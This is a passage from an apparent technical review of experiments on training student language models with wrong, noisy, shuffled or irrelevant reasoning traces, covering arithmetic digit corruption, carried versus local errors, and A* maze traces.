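In a larger study, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured familiarity across 11 teachers. They had each teacher, a reasoning model, write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five students on each teacher's solutions, for 55 pairs. They tested which properties of the traces predicted a student's later accuracy, using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two rankings match. The average surprisal of the traces had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.33 for the share of traces with verified correct answers.

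Both figures vary widely between students. For the largest student, Qwen-3-14B, the correlation was 0.24 for surprisal and 0.54 for correctness. For the smallest, Qwen-2.5-3B, it was 0.70 for surprisal and 0.10 for correctness. Familiar text may matter more to small students and correct answers more to large ones, but with only 11 teachers per student, correlations of around 0.5 often arise by chance.

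In a comparison of six teachers for the student Qwen-2.5-7B, the most familiar traces did not lead to the best score. Traces from Magistral-Small had the lowest average surprisal, 0.55, and led to a score of 47.6, while traces from Qwen-3-8B had a surprisal of 0.65 and led to 52.0. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B were by far the least familiar, with a surprisal of 1.36, and led to the lowest score, 42.7. It seems that traces can be either too unfamiliar or too familiar for a student to learn much from them.

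Yang and colleagues therefore combined surprisal with rank, which is a token's position in the student's list of likely next tokens. Rank 1 is the student's first choice. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

A low ratio is good, and means that the student gives the trace's tokens low probability but still ranks them near the top. This measure's correlation with later accuracy was 0.86 with a cut-off of 100 and 0.70 with a cut-off of 50.

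The authors also used these measures to choose training data, which is better evidence than a correlation. Each problem had 33 candidate traces, three from each teacher, and they chose one at random, by lowest surprisal, or by lowest ratio. The table gives each student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Student | Random trace | Lowest surprisal | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
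| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 |

Choosing the most familiar trace beat a random choice by about one point on average, while choosing by the ratio beat it by about seven. Familiarity alone is therefore a weak explanation, at least when all the candidates come from reasoning models. The paper offers no theory of why the ratio works, but the result is consistent with the behavioral hypothesis. A token with low probability and a high rank is part of something the student can already do but rarely does, and training could make it do that more often.

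### Correct steps in a wrong trace

The simplest explanation is that most of a wrong trace may be right. Chandra and colleagues give an example from their school-level word problems. Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, half the sugar in one bag spills, and the task is to find how much is left. The teacher gets the first three steps right, working out that each bag holds 6 kilos, that 3 kilos spilled and that 3 kilos remain in the torn bag. In the fourth step, it counts the three intact bags as 3 kilos each instead of 6, and gets 12 kilos instead of 21.

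The authors describe a set of traces as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \lambda P_c(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) P_e(y \mid x)$$

For a problem *x*, *P*<sub>c</sub> is the distribution of correct reasoning steps, *P*<sub>e</sub> is the distribution of incorrect ones, and λ is the share of steps that are correct. In the sugar example, λ is 0.75. Traces with right final answers and traces with wrong ones differ in λ, but both sets contain correct and incorrect steps. The hand-read samples support this, since some of the traces with correct answers contained unsound reasoning.

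The formula includes no mechanism for learning only the correct steps. A student that reproduced the mixture perfectly would make errors in a share 1 − λ of its steps, which would still be an improvement if it made more errors before training. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, one wrong step ruins the answer, and a student gets each step right 70 percent of the time. It solves the problem 3 percent of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). If it learns to copy traces whose steps are right 80 percent of the time, without filtering out any errors, it solves the problem 11 percent of the time.

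None of the traces in that training set reaches the right answer, because the researchers selected them for being wrong. The student still sometimes reaches it, because it learns individual steps and can combine ten correct ones. To match the training set exactly, it would also have to make at least one error in every solution, and that pattern is much harder to learn in a few passes through the data.

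By the same arithmetic, a better student that gets each step right 95 percent of the time solves the problem 60 percent of the time. Copying the same traces faithfully would lower that to 11 percent. The student can keep its score only if it discards the errors or barely trains.

There are reasons to expect a student to discard some errors. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work showing that neural networks learn consistent patterns before they fit particular exceptions. Correct steps look alike across problems, while slips vary. They compare this to children who develop a more regular grammar than their parents, who speak the language imperfectly. The comparison applies only to errors that vary, because a mistake the teacher always makes is itself a consistent pattern.

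Nobody measured λ in these experiments, so the formula remains an untested description. Testing it would require labeling the steps in each trace and checking whether λ predicts the gain.

### Where the explanations disagree

Chandra and colleagues separated familiarity from correct steps in one experiment, using the completely flawed traces they had prompted the teacher to write. In one trace, the problem is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed these flawed traces with correct-answer traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

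| Share of wholly flawed traces | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8 |

The nonsense was almost as familiar to the student as the correct traces, yet accuracy fell by about two thirds, so familiarity alone does not make a trace useful for training. The student trained only on nonsense scored below the 12 percent it had reached before training, so it had absorbed some of the bad reasoning.

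The starting loss barely reflects errors because it is an average over the whole trace. A wrong digit like the "13" in the pen example adds about 4.6 to the total loss, but in a trace of 400 tokens this raises the average by only 0.01, which is the difference in starting loss between the teacher's correct and wrong-answer traces. Once a trace has introduced an invented formula, the text that applies it is also fairly predictable.

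This experiment also limits the behavioral hypothesis. The flawed solutions still went step by step from the problem to a final answer, so the student should have improved if that outward form were enough. Yu and colleagues could reply that invented formulas aren't reasoning behavior, and they restrict their conclusion to traces with local flaws. But if the behavior has to include steps that follow from one another, the hypothesis comes close to the claim that students learn from correct steps. The two still differ on whether those steps teach the student some mathematics or only show it how to use the mathematics it has.

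Training a student on its own traces also tests whether familiarity helps, since no text should be more familiar to it. Gemma-2-2B reached 15 percent on MATH after training on its own wrong-answer traces and 19 percent after training on the teacher's. Llama-3.1-8B reached 20 percent with its own and 23 percent with the teacher's, although its own did slightly better when Chandra and colleagues averaged over the whole training run. The stronger teacher presumably got more steps right, which could outweigh its traces being less familiar.

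Li and colleagues' results suggest something similar. Before training, their student wrote 684 tokens per MATH problem. Training on short solutions cut this to 515 and lowered its accuracy, while training on long traces raised it to 3,972 and helped. The long traces were full of second thoughts and looked much less like the student's own writing. Li and colleagues didn't measure how surprising either kind was token by token, so length is only a stand-in for familiarity.

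Two further experiments would better distinguish between the explanations. The first would vary familiarity and correctness independently by rewriting wrong traces in two ways, one that changes the style but keeps the errors and one that corrects the errors but keeps the style. The second would sort the test problems by whether the student solved them at least once in its 16 attempts before training. If wrong traces only bring out existing ability, nearly all of the gain should be on problems the student had already solved. Yu and colleagues have the attempts needed for this comparison but report only totals.

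### Students that lack the ability

Only the explanation based on correct steps predicts a gain for a student that knows nothing relevant. A new way of working wouldn't help, because the student has no relevant knowledge for it to organize. Familiar text would be easier to learn from, but it still has to contain something worth learning.

Two results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a student's gains from training depend heavily on its existing ability. Li and colleagues gave one version eight attempts at each problem in OlympiadBench, and it solved fewer than 10 percent of them even when a checker picked its best attempt. Training on 17,000 correct long traces improved it only marginally. The instruction-tuned version that Yu and colleagues used solved 40 percent of the benchmark's problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.8 percent to 22.4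 percent after training on correct traces, and to 20.5 percent after training on wrong ones. The teachers, sampling settings and trace lengths also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with other students, which tended to gain more from training if they improved more when allowed several attempts.

Countdown comes closest to testing whether wrong traces can teach a new ability, because the untrained students scored zero on it without examples. Wrong traces gave about half the gain of correct ones. This doesn't prove that they taught a new ability, because the students may have learned little more than the rules of the puzzle. Before training, they could already solve some of the puzzles when shown four examples, and Chandra and colleagues kept only wrong traces whose final expression followed the rules.

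A student that really starts from nothing would also have trouble discarding errors. A student that can already multiply gives "13" a low probability after "4 × 3 =", and a few passes through the data may not change that. Without that skill, a student can learn which product is right only from how often each appears in the traces.

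## Errors that stay in one step and errors that carry forward

Havrilla and Iyer tested how rare correct answers can be in a set of traces before a student model can no longer learn a new skill from them. They trained a very small model on arithmetic traces written by a program, which let them control every error.

### Putting errors into a trace

Their student was Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters. For each task they generated 20,000 traces, trained the student on them for ten passes, and tested it on 1,000 new problems. The tasks were addition and subtraction of numbers with up to ten digits, multiplication and division of numbers with up to five digits, a mixture of all four operations, and finding the median of up to ten numbers. The program prints each variable as its value changes, much like a pupil's written working.

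After training on clean traces, this student got 91 percent of multiplications and 97 percent of medians right, compared with 40 and 31 percent after training on the answers alone.

The table shows how the two kinds of error would affect the sum 47 + 38, in a simplified version of the program's format.

| Version | Ones column | Tens column | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 85 |
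| Local error | 7 + 8 = 19, write 5, carry 1 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 85 |
| Carried error | 7 + 8 = 19, write 9, carry 1 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 89 |

For local errors, Havrilla and Iyer varied the share of traces that contain any noise and the intensity, which is the chance that the program changes each digit in a noisy trace. For carried errors, the intensity is the chance that the program alters a number when creating it. They never altered the numbers in the question.

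### How many digits can be wrong

The student learned addition perfectly even when 70 percent of the digits in every trace were corrupted. With 90 percent corrupted, it learned nothing. The paper puts the start of the collapse at 75 percent in one passage and 80 percent in another.

Students trained on noisy answers without traces did much worse. Their accuracy on addition fell linearly to zero as the share of noisy answers rose to 100 percent, and the intensity of the noise hardly mattered.

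The median task was also more fragile. Accuracy changed little when a quarter of the digits were wrong, but it dropped to about half when more of them were. Most failures were on lists with an even number of entries, where the student has to average the two middle numbers. It could still sort a list and copy out the middle entry, but it could no longer reliably halve a sum.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a student that had almost 80 times as many parameters and already knew arithmetic. They replaced a share of the digits in their 4,618 correct traces with random ones. The retained gains below are relative to 54.2, the untrained student's mean score on four benchmarks.

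| Digits replaced | Average score | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.3 | 100% |
| 20% | 64.5 | 85% |
| 50% | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% | 62.0 | 64% |
| 100% | 2.7 | negative |

Replacing 70 percent of the digits in the traces erased more than a third of the gain from training on clean traces, a loss the paper describes as only 4.3 points. On the 500 MATH problems, the student scored 84.8 before training, 89.2 after training on clean traces and 85.6 after training on the altered traces, so it kept only 0.8 points of the 4.4-point gain.

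Havrilla and Iyer expected larger models to withstand all kinds of noise better, but at 100 percent noise, size and prior knowledge didn't help. A student that solved 85 percent of MATH problems before training solved 5 percent afterwards, because it had learned the only regularity in those traces, that digits are random.

### Why learning fails so abruptly

The collapse makes sense once one counts how often the right digit still appears. Li and colleagues replaced digits with a random number from 0 to 9, so one replacement in ten puts the original digit back. If each digit has a chance *r* of replacement, the right digit appears with probability

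$$P(\text{right}) = 1 - 0.9r$$

and each of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.1*r*. Havrilla and Iyer write only that they flip digits at random. If a flip always produces a different digit, the right one appears with probability 1 − *r* and each wrong one with probability *r*/9.

| *r* | Any digit: right / each wrong | Always a different digit: right / each wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.80 / 0.02 |
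| 0.5 | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 / 0.07 | 0.30 / 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.11 |

At *r* = 0.7, the right digit is still four or five times as common as any single wrong one. Twenty thousand additions contain each pair of digits, such as 7 and 8, several hundred times. If a pair occurs 500 times, the definition that Li and colleagues used would give the right result about 185 times and each wrong one about 35 times, so a student that learns the most common result for each pair learns to add.

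At 0.9, it matters whether a flip always changes the digit. If it does, the right digit is exactly as common as each wrong one, which would explain why addition failed there. The two experiments would also have failed at the same point, because replacing 100 percent of digits by the method of Li and colleagues changes 90 percent of them. If a flip could return the original digit, the right digit would still be about twice as common as any other at 0.9, and the failure would need another cause. A collapse at 75 or 80 percent would need another cause under either definition.

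The training loss produces the same picture. Averaged over many traces, a training step changes the student's score for digit *j* in proportion to

$$f_j - p_j$$

where *f* is the share of traces that have digit *j* in that place and *p* is the probability the student currently gives it. Suppose a student starts out giving the right digit a probability of 0.95 and trains on traces with *r* = 0.7. Training lowers that probability as long as it is above 0.37, and raises each wrong digit towards 0.07. The right digit never loses first place. At *r* = 1, training pulls all ten digits towards 0.10, and whatever the student knew about the sum disappears from its predictions.

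Whether these errors show up in the student's answers depends on how it picks each token. At *r* = 0.7, it gets every digit right if it always writes its most probable token, but if it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it gets each digit right only 37 percent of the time and a three-digit number 5 percent of the time. The 32-billion-parameter student could not have averaged 62.0 by sampling digits from such a distribution. Either it mostly wrote its most probable digits, or training stopped before its probabilities had moved that far. The second is less likely because the same training settings erased its ability to do arithmetic in the run at 100 percent.

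A student can also lower its loss by memorizing the random digits in each trace, which would hurt it on new problems, but this takes longer. The wrong digits differ from trace to trace, so their effects on the student mostly cancel out, while the right digit pushes it in the same direction every time. Neural networks tend to learn consistent patterns first, as Chandra and colleagues note, so brief training favors the right digit as long as the wrong ones vary.

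The cancelling may also explain why the students trained only on answers did so badly. A ten-digit sum almost never occurs twice in the training data, and without a trace the student isn't shown the small sums within it, which do recur. It therefore has far fewer repetitions from which to work out the right digit. In the clean-data comparison, the answer-only students also trained for 100 passes instead of 10. If the noisy runs used the same settings, these students had ten times as many passes in which to memorize wrong answers, so the noisy comparison overstates how much the traces themselves protect a student.

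### Does the student check several earlier steps?

Havrilla and Iyer explain the tolerance differently. They suggest that the student predicts each token from several earlier steps at once, so the correct steps outweigh a single wrong one. In their example, the solution to a linear equation has an error in its third line, but the first two lines still indicate the correct fourth line. They don't measure which earlier tokens the student uses.

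Counting and looking back are compatible, because the trace a student reads during training is as noisy as the digits it has to predict. Take the last digit of 7 + 8 and suppose the student uses only the two copies of these digits in the trace just before it. A sum is useful for learning only if both copies and the result have survived. Under uniform replacement, the chance that the result matches the two copied digits is

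$$0.1 + 0.9(1 - r)^3$$

if one ignores carrying. At *r* = 0.7 this is 0.124, against 0.097 for each other digit, or 62 occurrences against 49 in 500. That is a very weak signal. If the student uses the digits in the question instead, the chance is 0.37 against 0.07. So a student that learned addition from these traces almost certainly looked beyond the previous line.

The student may not have compared several steps, though, since the question was always intact and an addition question contains everything needed to solve it. Corrupting the numbers in the question as well would show whether the student relied on it, because a student that did would then do much worse.

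The results on harder tasks fit the idea that the student needs some reliable source for each step. Local errors did more harm in the mixture of four operations than in addition alone. Many of the failures on the mixture came from additions and subtractions inside a multiplication or division. The program does these without showing its working, so the student has to produce each result in one step from numbers that exist only in the noisy trace, and each sum rarely occurs again. Halving a number in the median task has the same problem.

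Havrilla and Iyer also put six worked traces in a prompt for GPT-4, without training it. With clean examples, GPT-4 got 92 percent of ten-digit additions right. As the share of examples with local digit errors rose, its accuracy fell steadily towards zero, much like that of the small student trained without traces. GPT-4 could look back at earlier steps, like the student trained on traces, but it had six examples instead of 20,000. This suggests that repetition protects a model more than looking back does, although the two models differ in too many ways to settle it. They note that earlier work found prompting fairly insensitive to wrong steps when the examples were in ordinary language. They think their result differs because their traces follow an unusual procedure, which GPT-4 had to learn from the examples alone.

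### Local errors in a more recent student

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested local errors on Qwen3-4B. Their task applies a list of operations, such as reversing the order or doubling each letter, to a sequence of Greek letters. Each step of a trace lists the operation, the sequence before it, the sequence after it and the remaining operations. Liang et al. corrupted 5, 10 or 20 percent of all steps by deleting two of these four items or replacing them with random symbols.

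The table shows the accuracy of students trained on three-step problems, averaged over three runs.

| Steps damaged | 3-step problems | 5-step problems | 7-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| 5% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 90.5 |
| 10% | 99.5 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 99.4 | 96.6 | 90.7 |

The damage had no visible effect, as the counting argument predicts. Damaging two of four items in 20 percent of steps leaves the resulting sequence correct in about 90 percent of all steps, which is far from the point where addition collapsed. Each step also begins by repeating the sequence that the previous step produced. Removing this kind of repetition from clean traces lowered accuracy on seven-step problems from 85 to 68 percent. The experiment didn't combine the two changes, so it doesn't show whether repetition protects a student from noise.

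Their test on school mathematics shows a small loss at doses where counting predicts none. They trained two students on 30,000 worked solutions and, in a share of these, either deleted one random step or changed its numerical result, with equal probability. When half of the solutions had a damaged step, Qwen2.5-3B scored 75.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 64.4 before training and 79.2 after training on clean solutions, so it kept 76 percent of the gain from clean training. Llama2-7B scored 2.5 percent before training, 39.1 after clean solutions and 37.7 after the damaged set, keeping 96 percent of the gain.

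Liang and colleagues describe these scores as fluctuating within a narrow band. For Llama2-7B the difference is about the size of the variation between runs, but for Qwen2.5-3B it is six times that size, and accuracy falls with each increase from 5 percent to 50 percent. Still, Qwen2.5-3B discarded most of the errors, even though about a quarter of its training solutions contained a wrong number. If it had made such errors in a quarter of its own solutions, and each had led to a wrong answer, its accuracy would have fallen by about 20 points. It fell by 3.5, and some of that may come from the deleted steps.

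### Why carried errors do more damage

Havrilla and Iyer found that a student model could still learn addition when 70 percent of digits contained errors that stayed in one step. When errors carried forward, an error intensity above 0.5 destroyed performance on every task. Above 0.3, the student could not learn how to halve a number in the median task or when to do so.

It isn't obvious why, because each of the two flawed traces has exactly one false line. In the trace with a carried error, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 is still true, and so is every other line that starts from the altered number. Both traces would be equally useful to a student that learned arithmetic line by line.

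Part of the answer is that the two intensities measure different things. Suppose each number in a trace depends on the one before, and the program alters each new number with probability 0.3. The tenth number is then correct only if none of the first ten were altered, which has a probability of 0.7 to the tenth power, or 3 percent. With local errors at 0.7, every digit has a 37 percent chance of being correct, however far along the trace it is. The same intensity can therefore produce very different amounts of wrong text for the two kinds of error.

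Carried errors also make the question useless for checking later steps. With local errors, a student can work out the true value of any step from the question and learn that most wrong digits are accidents. After a carried error, the value worked out from the question no longer matches the one the trace uses. The student can still learn the arithmetic by relying on the previous line, but then it stops using the question, the only source that is always correct.

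A carried error can also change the shape of a trace. If the addition program stops when no digits remain and an error turns the remaining 0 into a 7, the program works through a column that doesn't exist. In a median trace, errors can change which numbers the program compares and swaps. *Training LLMs with Noisy Algorithmic Chain of Thought*, a workshop abstract by Havrilla, describes dynamic noise as altering both the form and the content of a trace, while static noise preserves the form. The later paper adds that carried errors can make traces much longer, which makes it harder for the student to pick out the correct parts. The student learns from such traces that a calculation may go on for any number of steps.

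These experiments don't separate the three causes. One could separate them by keeping the number of steps fixed and letting only the values carry forward, or by comparing local and carried errors at equal shares of wrong tokens. Carrying an error forward may not be harmful in itself, because the wrong-answer traces that helped students so much in the mathematics experiments almost always contain carried errors. A mistake that no later step uses can't change the final answer unless it occurs in the answer itself. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the teacher started a cancellation one term too late, and the error led to a final answer of 503/2. Students trained on thousands of traces like this kept at least 79 percent of their gain.

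Those traces differ from the arithmetic ones in the number and pattern of their errors. They may contain a single slip in an otherwise ordinary solution, while a program that alters three numbers in ten leaves little connection between the question and the answer. The students also already knew much of the mathematics, but Pythia-410m had to learn its procedures from the traces.

Havrilla and Iyer suspect that traces written by large models contain many local errors and few that carry forward, because these models usually understand the overall solution and make mistakes in the details. This seems only half right, since a model reads its own earlier steps before writing the next one, and later steps tend to build on a mistake unless the model notices it. It may matter more that the overall plan survives the mistake.

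### Traces that are wrong throughout

Havrilla and Iyer applied the noise to every trace in most of their training runs with carried errors. In the workshop abstract, they report that carried errors did more damage than local ones even when only part of the data was noisy, but they give no figures. The closest test in ordinary language is by Chandra and colleagues, who mixed correct-answer traces with wholly flawed ones.

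The student's accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed traces grew. Untrained and without examples, it scored 12 percent. It kept 55 percent of its gain over that baseline when a quarter of the traces were flawed, 18 percent when half were, and none when three quarters were. With four examples in the prompt, the untrained student scored 17 percent. Among the mixtures containing flawed traces, only the one with a quarter flawed beat that score, by one point.

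Some of this loss comes from having fewer good traces. A mixture with 50 percent flawed traces has half as many correct ones, and the authors report no run on the correct half alone. But having fewer good traces can't explain the end of the series, where the student dropped from 12 percent to 8 and solved 20 fewer of the 500 test problems. A student that ignored the flawed traces would have stayed at 12 percent. The real loss may be larger, because the authors report the best score from each run.

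The counting argument fails here because the errors in the flawed traces aren't random. Apart from its invented formulas, the lemonade trace contains no false arithmetic, but it calculates the wrong things. Errors in 7 + 8 can cancel because that sum occurs hundreds of times in a set of additions, whereas the lemonade problem doesn't come up again in a hundred other versions with the right method. The student has to learn from merely similar problems how to choose a method, and every flawed trace among them is a bad example. A model asked to invent mistakes may also repeat a few tricks, such as needless roots, which would give the student a pattern to copy.

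This student scored 19 percent with the ordinary wrong-answer traces and 18 percent with the mildest mixture, in which a quarter of the solutions were nonsense. Every final answer in the ordinary set was wrong, yet the set did no more harm than the mixture, which gives a rough idea of how wrong those traces are.

Havrilla and Iyer recommend that developers remove traces with large amounts of carried error and worry less about low or moderate amounts of local error. Checking the final answer is a crude way to do this, because it rejects the lemonade trace but also the one that ends in 503/2, which has a sound method and one misplaced term.

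## Missing, shuffled and irrelevant steps

Checking final answers also lets through traces with shuffled or missing steps. Li and colleagues found that such damage can erase all of a student's gains from training. But in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found that students trained on traces from different problems did about as well as students trained on traces that matched their problems, and sometimes much better.

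### Three ways to break a long trace

Each trace that Li and colleagues used contains the teacher's long stretch of thoughts, followed by a clean solution that explains the answer step by step. The researchers changed only the thoughts. They had another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, split the thoughts into steps, with a new step wherever the teacher backtracked, checked its work or otherwise changed course. They then deleted, shuffled or replaced 33, 67 or 100 percent of the steps in the same 4,618 correct traces. When they replaced steps, which they call insertion, they used random steps from correct traces for other problems.

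The table shows the students' average scores on four mathematics benchmarks. The student trained on intact traces scored 66.3. The untrained student scored 54.2, or 56.7 according to the average given in the paper.

| Change to the steps | 33% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

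Shuffling every step left the student performing about as well as before training. Deleting or replacing every step made it perform worse, even though every training text still ended in a correct, complete solution.

Deleting all the thoughts leaves only that final solution, and the student learned to write short solutions too. On MATH it wrote 482 tokens per problem, compared with 684 before training and 3,551 after training on intact traces. Training on the short solutions from the problem collection had a similar effect.

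Brevity can't explain the other two results. Students trained on fully shuffled or fully replaced steps wrote more than 5,300 tokens per MATH problem and still did no better than the untrained student. They also learned the disorder in their training traces. More than 92 percent of the responses from the model trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", with nothing before it to reconsider. A new step starts where the teacher changes course, so many steps open with such a word, and after shuffling any of them can come first. The student trained on replaced steps would introduce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

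Maya's shuffled trace, which uses the total before working it out, suggests why shuffling does so much harm. A good student model can do that sum without writing it out. In a competition problem, the missing result may depend on a page of algebra, and the most the student can learn is to write down a plausible number. A step from another problem is even harder to predict, because nothing in the question leads to it.

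### Removing the words for second thoughts

One theory is that long traces help mainly by teaching the student to use words such as "wait" and "let me check", which prompt a model to reconsider. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini find the sentences containing such words, then removing 20, 50 or 100 percent of them. The students averaged 62.3, 65.9 and 63.0, respectively. With all of these sentences removed, the student still kept 73 percent of the gain over the baseline of 54.2.

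Removing half of the sentences did less harm than removing a fifth. Losing the words can't sensibly explain that, which suggests that differences of three or four points between these students may mean little. The results for all three kinds of structural damage at 33 percent fall within that range of each other, as does the result for training on wrong answers, 63.1. At this level, damage to structure and damage to content did about the same harm, despite the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

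At the highest level of damage, the order reverses, and wrong digits do more harm than misplaced steps. Replacing every digit gave 2.7, far below any score in the table above. The two kinds of damage have no common scale, because changing a third of the digits isn't obviously more or less severe than moving a third of the steps. The comparison supports the narrower claim that students tolerate a large share of wrong digits but not of misplaced steps.

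### When a partial trace is worse than none

Havrilla and Iyer deleted lines from their program-written addition traces. The small student's accuracy hardly changed as long as some traces in the training set were intact. Accuracy fell once every trace had gaps, to a low of 0.6 when the program deleted each line with probability 0.75. It rose to 0.91 when the program deleted all the lines.

When every line is removed, the student learns to write the answer straight after the question, which it can do fairly well for addition. When most lines are removed, it has to predict which few lines come next, and the authors attribute the dip in accuracy to the variety of forms a trace can take. A 20-line trace that keeps a random five lines can take 15,504 forms, while one that keeps none has only one. GPT-4 showed a similar dip and recovery when the authors put damaged examples in its prompt.

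Li and colleagues' student models didn't recover when all the thoughts were removed. The problems were too hard to solve in a few lines, so leaving out the thoughts every time didn't help.

The position of the missing steps also matters. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, 2026) fine-tuned two pretrained students on 1,000 long traces after cutting out different parts. The table gives the average score on AIME 2024, MATH and GPQA-Diamond.

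| Part of the trace kept | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| Beginning and end | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Beginning only | 73.7 | 61.0 |
| End only | 71.8 | 57.0 |
| Random steps | 70.9 | 58.2 |

Cutting out the middle of each trace did not hurt performance, while keeping the same number of randomly chosen steps lowered it by 2.6 points for the larger student and 5.7 for the smaller one. The paper's proposed explanation is that a pretrained student can fill in the middle from what it already knows. The single cut also has the advantage of leaving only one unexplained jump per trace, while random selection leaves many.

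Hwang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 shorten the traces while preserving the essential reasoning. The larger student scored 60.1 when trained on these summaries, 13 points lower than with the full traces. The researchers suspect that summarizing disrupts the wording and underlying structure of the traces. The student may also have learned to write short answers.

### Traces from the wrong maze

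Valmeekam and colleagues used a task in which a program can check everything. The student sees a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and must write a legal path. The traces record a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* repeatedly picks the most promising cell it has seen so far, which is the one with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start to cell *n*, and *h* is the distance from *n* to the goal, ignoring walls. Suppose the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5). When the search reaches the free cell (1,4), *g* is 1 and *h* is 1 + 1 = 2, and the trace records "create 1 4 c1 c2". When the search finishes with a cell, the trace records a "close" line in the same format.

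Each student had about 380 million parameters and trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For the swapped data set, the researchers kept every maze and its correct path but replaced the trace with one from a different maze, so each trace was a complete, correct and orderly search of the wrong maze.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which the student wrote a legal path. The first three columns cover mazes without loops, built with three different algorithms. The last two cover mazes that are more like caves, with loops and open spaces.

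| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, own trace | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped trace | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, own trace | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped trace | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

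Among students trained on Wilson mazes, those given swapped traces did as well as those given correct traces on familiar mazes and better on one unfamiliar type. Among students trained on random walls, those given swapped traces did better on every type, with the largest gaps on the familiar type and the type most similar to it. This second result held with a different random initialization, where students scored 86.8 on random walls with swapped traces and 64.9 with correct ones. None of the traces written by the students given swapped traces was a valid search of the maze they were solving.

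The swapped student solved 83 percent of Wilson mazes and the path-only student solved 10 percent, so even irrelevant traces helped. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the trace works like extra text in a prompt, which can improve a model's answer without meaning anything to a reader. Another possibility is that a student without pretraining first has to learn what a grid is. A path contains few tokens, while each A* trace contains thousands that repeatedly show which coordinates are adjacent, even if the trace comes from another maze. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

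Training on the right traces can be worse than training on wrong ones, because a student that relies on its trace is vulnerable to every mistake in it. The validator couldn't parse 31 to 36 percent of the traces from students trained on the right ones, compared with 4 to 10 percent for the swapped students. Bad traces didn't hurt the swapped students, because they had to find the path from the maze itself.

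A further experiment, in which the researchers swapped only some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes, supports this reading. Accuracy fell at first, then rose as the share of swapped traces approached 100 percent, until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with no swapping. Students with a quarter, half and three quarters of their traces swapped solved 64.7, 61.8 and 60.0 percent of Wilson mazes. A student that sees some relevant traces has a reason to use traces, and the irrelevant ones then mislead it. If every trace is irrelevant, the student can learn to ignore them. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than meaning, which also fits the results of deleting lines in the addition experiment.

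### Why the experiments disagree

The obvious difference is that Li and colleagues started from a capable pretrained model, while Valmeekam and colleagues mostly trained models from scratch. An appendix to the maze paper shows how much this matters. There, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with A* traces written as English sentences from a template.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
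|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Path only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Own trace | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped trace | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

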